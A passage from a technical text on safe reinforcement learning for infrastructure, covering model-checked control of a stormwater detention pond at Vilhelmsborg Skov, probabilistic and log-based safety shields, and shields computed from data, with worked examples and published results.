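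## Stormwater ponds: learning only among actions proven safe

In most of the cases so far, someone trained the controller first and then tried to find out how often it fails. For a transmission grid, this can take an impractical number of simulated runs. A program can instead work out which actions are safe in each state before training, and the learning algorithm then chooses only among those. If the program identifies the safe actions correctly, the learned controller has no unsafe action to choose, so nobody needs to check it.

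*Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a model of a pond at Vilhelmsborg Skov, south of Aarhus, Denmark.

### The pond, the valve and the rain

A detention pond collects rainwater from roads and roofs and releases it slowly into a stream. This protects the stream from sudden floods and gives dirt time to settle in the pond. Most ponds have a fixed outlet, which caps the outflow at the same value in all weather. With an adjustable valve, a controller could empty the pond before a storm and hold water back at other times.

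The volume V of water above the pond's permanent level changes at the rate

dV/dt = inflow − outflow,

except that it cannot fall below zero or rise once the pond is full. In a full pond, the surplus spills over into the stream. The inflow depends on the depth S of rainwater on the streets, which follows

dS/dt = rain − k · S.

The constant k describes how fast the streets drain, and the inflow is k · S times the area of the neighbourhood.

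In the model, dry and wet spells alternate. A forecast gives limits on each spell's length and rain intensity, and the model draws the actual values at random between those limits. Goorden and colleagues took the five showers of 5 to 7 September 2019 from Danish weather records and let the values deviate by 10% either way. The third dry spell, for example, lasts between 1,376 and 1,682 minutes.

Once an hour, the controller chooses one of three valve settings. The medium one releases 95 litres per second, like the present fixed outlet. The small one releases a quarter of that and the large one 1.5 times as much. The pond must not overflow at any time during the three days. Subject to this, the water should stand as high as possible, because particles settle better in a fuller pond. The model therefore charges a cost that grows at the rate

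1 − w/W,

where w is the water level above the permanent level and W is its maximum, 300 centimetres. The two aims conflict, since a full pond has no room for the next shower.

### Treating the rain as an opponent

Goorden and colleagues used Uppaal Stratego, a tool that combines model checking with reinforcement learning. In the first of two steps, the tool ignores all probabilities and assumes that an imaginary opponent picks the worst spell lengths and intensities within the limits. For each situation, it computes the largest set of safe actions, which contains every action after which the controller can still avoid an overflow, whatever the opponent does.

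A simplified pond shows the calculation. It overflows above level 10. In each hour of rain, up to 4 units of water flow in, and the outlet releases 1, 2 or 3 units, depending on the setting. With one hour of rain left, the large setting lets the level rise by at most 1, so it is safe up to level 9. With two hours left, the level after the first hour must be no higher than 9, so the large setting is safe only up to level 8. The other limits follow in the same way:

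| Hours of rain still possible | Small setting safe up to level | Medium setting safe up to level | Large setting safe up to level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

At level 6 with three hours of rain possible, the medium and large settings are safe and the small one is not. At level 8, no setting is safe. The table does not depend on how often three hours of the heaviest rain occurs, as long as it is possible.

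The second step uses the probabilities again. The learning algorithm simulates runs with random rain, chooses only among the safe actions and estimates the future cost of each. At level 6, it would probably learn to choose the medium setting, which keeps more water in the pond. Because the water level is continuous, the tool groups similar levels and splits the groups as it learns. A neural network could also learn to choose among the same safe actions.

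### Results against the fixed outlet

The simulations covered three days, or 4,320 minutes. Dividing the published costs by this time gives the average water level:

| Starting level | Outlet | Cost | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | fixed | 2,026 | 159 cm |
| 100 cm | learned control | 2,480 | 128 cm |
| 0 cm | fixed | 2,945 | 95 cm |
| 0 cm | learned control | 2,409 | 133 cm |

When the water started at 100 centimetres, the pond with the fixed outlet overflowed in one of ten plotted runs, and the expected overflow time was 1.8 minutes. The learned controller avoided overflow by keeping the water lower, which raised the cost by 22%. When the water started at the permanent level, the controller held more water back and reduced the cost by 18%. When it started at 150 centimetres, the tool found no safe strategy. Goorden and colleagues suggest using this result to warn the operator,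 who can then act before an overflow.

The comparison gives the learned controller an advantage because its large outlet setting releases 142.5 litres per second, while the permit for this pond allows only 95. The safety condition covers only overflow, so it does not stop the controller from exceeding the permit. A fixed outlet of the larger size might also have prevented the overflow.

No field trial appears to have followed, and Goorden and colleagues note that measured water levels are scarce. Later work has extended the simulations. *STOMPC*, by Goorden, Jensen and colleagues, presents a framework that uses the tool for model-predictive control, in which a program keeps recomputing the strategy from the latest state. The strategoutil documentation page *Storm water detention pond* shows how to connect the framework to SWMM, a detailed drainage simulator, so that the controller is tested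 on a different model from the one it learned on.

In *Optimal Control Synthesis under Sensing Noise*, Kim added random errors to the measured water level, which raised the control cost from 3,074 without noise to 3,575 at the highest noise level. Kim left calibrating the model with measurements from Vilhelmsborg Skov to future work. In *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, Kim, Goorden and colleagues model the pond with noisy sensors as a partially observable system. Kim, Larsen and colleagues extend the method to several connected ponds.

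### What "safe" rests on

The guarantee covers only rain within the assumed limits. A shower may last up to 10% longer than forecast and be up to 10% heavier, so it can bring at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the forecast amount. A real forecast can miss a shower, but Goorden and colleagues built theirs from rain that had already been recorded, so it had the right number of showers at roughly the right times. They also averaged the intensity over each shower, which smooths out short cloudbursts.

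Wider limits cover more weather but leave fewer safe actions. If up to 5 units could flow into the simplified pond each hour instead of 4, the level could rise by 2 an hour even at the large setting, so the highest safe level before three hours of rain would fall from 7 to 4.

An operator who knows how often the rain exceeds the limits can turn the guarantee into a reliability bound. Suppose the rain stays within the limits in 999 of 1,000 three-day periods, and every period starts at a water level from which the pond is safe. The probability of an overflow is then at most 0.001 per period, or about 12% per year. A pond that may overflow only once in a century would need much wider limits.

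A more basic doubt is whether the absence of overflow was proven, because the water level is continuous. The game in the first step is a timed game, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. A water level that follows a differential equation does not fit into it directly. According to a footnote, Goorden and colleagues built the no-overflow condition into the learning query, which works with simulated runs. Unless a separate proof covers all runs, the absence of overflow has therefore been shown only in simulation. Ten runs without an overflow are compatible with an overflow probability of up to 31%.

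A proof for continuous levels could divide them into cells, as the aircraft study did. The program would treat every level in a cell as the highest level in that cell, so with cells one unit high, level 6.2 would count as 7. Only the large setting would then count as safe before three hours of rain. A similar approach works for a sensor with a known maximum error, since the program can add that error to each reading. In both cases, the margin rules out some actions that are actually safe.

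The three-day horizon creates an incentive similar to the one in the bridge model. Since the cost is lowest when the pond is full, the controller can reduce the cost by filling the pond towards the end of the third day, even if heavy rain is due on the fourth. Recomputing the strategy as new forecasts arrive should largely prevent this.

### Limits on risk instead of a ban

A shield is a component that lets a controller take only actions shown to be safe in a model. A strict shield is of little use for the pump station, where every action carries some risk of total failure. A probabilistic shield instead permits actions whose risk stays below a limit.

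In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the risk of an action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vmin(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Vmin(s′) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The formula therefore assumes that the controller takes action a once and acts as safely as possible from then on. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield permits the least risky ones.

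A shield can remove forbidden actions before the controller chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacing choices works with any learning algorithm, though it can bias what the controller learns. Pranger and Könighofer tested removing actions beforehand in a grid world where the controller may slip into lava. With the shield's limits set to 0.01 and 0.001, the controller rarely fell into the lava during training. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

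This kind of limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over a series of decisions can exceed it. Suppose the pump station has one working pump, and its operator accepts a probability of total failure within two days of at most 0.06, which the shield uses as its limit. Running the pump without repair today and repairing it tomorrow has a failure probability of 0.0595, so the shield permits running it today. Tomorrow, running it without repair again has a failure probability of 0.05, so the shield permits that too. A controller that runs the pump without repair on both days has a failure probability of 0.0975, although the shield permitted each decision.

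If the shield checks the risk over the next two days each morning, it will permit running on for a month, and the failure probability reaches 0.785. To keep the two-day total below 0.06, the shield needs a record of the previous day's action. After a day of running on, it must require a repair. After an unsuccessful repair, it can permit running on, because the total for those two days is 0.0345.

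### Why no shield permits every safe controller

Memory solves only part of the problem. Suppose a storm damages either pump A or pump B, each with probability 0.5. An immediate repair carries no risk, while waiting until Monday leads to total failure with probability 0.1. The operator permits a failure probability of 0.05.

A controller that waits only when pump A is damaged fails with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, which is acceptable. A controller that waits only when pump B is damaged is also acceptable, but one that waits in both cases fails with probability 10%. When pump A is damaged and the controller tries to wait, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done if pump B had been damaged. A shield that permits waiting for both pumps lets an unsafe controller through, while one that forbids waiting for either pump interferes with a safe controller.

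Heck and colleagues prove with an example of this kind that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave every safe controller unrestricted in every MDP. They also examine two simple compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the situations that did not arise, so it would permit waiting for both pumps. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour in those situations, which keeps the guarantee, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

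Their better solution builds the shield from a log of choices. The program checks the choices in order and permits each one if the worst controller that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order of the log therefore affects which choices are permitted. If waiting for pump A comes first, the shield permits it and later refuses waiting for pump B.

The program can also start without a log and extend the shield between runs, but it must not extend it during a run. If each run started with the original shield and added whichever wait came up first, the shield would permit waiting for A in some runs and for B in others, and the failure probability would again be 10%.

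These are some of the results for controllers trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. "Log-based" refers to the shield built in advance from recorded choices:

| Task | Failure without shield | Limit | Safest actions only: actions permitted | Per-step shield: failure | Per-step shield: actions permitted | Log-based shield: failure | Log-based shield: actions permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
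| Battery-powered device | 0.479 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.479 | 100% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Drone, small grid | 0.240 | 0.2 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 | 66% |
| Drone, large grid | 0.912 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.139 | 92% | 0.200 | 74% |

The per-step shield had no effect in the first two tasks. In the third, it happened to meet the limit and blocked fewer actions than the log-based shield. Nobody could have relied on it to meet the limit, because its own limit applies to single steps and guarantees nothing about a whole run.

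The log-based shield was fast enough for most infrastructure. It handled at least 1,600 queries per second and used less than 500 megabytes of memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The method requires the exact transition probabilities.

### Shields computed from data

An operator who has only records of past operation can compute a shield from an interval MDP. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines such a shield with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from existing records without trying out any actions. One version of the method changes the old policy only where the records contain enough examples, and the shield also removes risky actions from that policy.

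The intervals must all hold together with a chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments. If N is the number of times the records contain an action in a given state, the margin around each estimated probability is

√( ln(2m/0.1) / (2N) ),

where m is the number of possible transitions in the whole model. The pump station has seven uncertain transitions, so 100 repair days give a margin of 0.157. With one failure in those 100 days, the upper limit for the daily failure probability is 0.167. The exact binomial interval at the same confidence would end at about 0.068. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 24,700 repair days. Galesloot and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity and say that tighter intervals may be possible.

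Each experiment ran 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a maze with two moving ghosts and 118,000 states. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the average result of the worst ten runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, for every amount of data. With enough data, results with and without a shield were generally similar.

The method guarantees, with 90% confidence, that every permitted action leaves the controller a way to keep the risk below the limit from that point on. Galesloot and colleagues deliberately ignore risks already taken, so the limit applies to each step separately, and the pump station's month of running on would still be possible. They also assume that the operator knows which transitions can occur, so a failure mode missing from the model would have no interval, however wide the others were.

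Without records, the controller has to collect data while it operates. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the program counts transitions as the controller learns and recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 training runs. Its per-step limit was 5%.

The shield made a large difference in two of the five tasks. In one, the controller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. The trained controller failed in 40.1% of runs without the shield and in none with it, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In the other, the controller collects rewards near a gravity well. The shield cut failures from 99.2% to 3.9% of runs, and the reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27.

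The road is 100 steps long, so the shield had to look far enough ahead. When it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the controller took the dangerous road and failed as often as it did without a shield.

In an aircraft task, the trained controllers still failed in 8.3% of runs. Updating the shield more often raised the failure rate, which was 12.9% with updates every 250 runs and 7.0% with updates every 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a cautious shield can cause harm here by keeping the controller on the first tolerable route, even if a safer one exists, because that route produces the most data and therefore the narrowest intervals.

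The controller also needs to try actions whose risk it doesn't yet know, so in 5% of steps it ignores the shield and picks an action at random. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these trials to permitted actions, the controller stopped exploring after finding one acceptable route, and in two tasks it missed better ones. Their standard settings also update intervals with a method that has no statistical guarantee. The procedure may reduce accidents during learning, but it does not guarantee a limit on them, so it would be hard to justify at a pond above a residential area.

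### Does a shield only move the problem into the model?

Galesloot and colleagues point out that all of a shield's guarantees depend on its model, and that it is usually unrealistic to assume such a model exists. Pranger and Könighofer call building one "a formidable challenge". One could object that a shield just replaces an unverified network with an unverified model.

But checking a trained network with COOL-MC also depends on a model. A shield has to consider every available action, so it needs the full MDP, which for the three bridges has 50.9 million transitions instead of the induced chain's 227,468. However, the shield's model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. A pond controller might use electricity prices, camera images and a year of stored measurements. An induced chain would have to include all of them, while the shield's game against the rain needs only the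 water in the pond and on the streets, the valve and the forecast.

Within its model, a shield's safety guarantee also holds for controllers that have memory or keep learning. Pranger and Könighofer's software still lists every state individually, so shields are better suited to a pond, whose safety depends on a few quantities, than to a transmission grid.

Blocked actions are harder to avoid. A shield blocks some actions of good controllers too, because it has to guard against what a bad one might do. In Heck and colleagues' small drone task, a cautious controller failed with probability 0.014 without a shield, far below the limit of 0.2. The log-based shield still blocked about 14% of its actions, and a shield that allowed only the safest actions blocked 45%. Checking this controller alone would have shown that it needed no shield, but the operator would have to repeat the check after every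 retraining.
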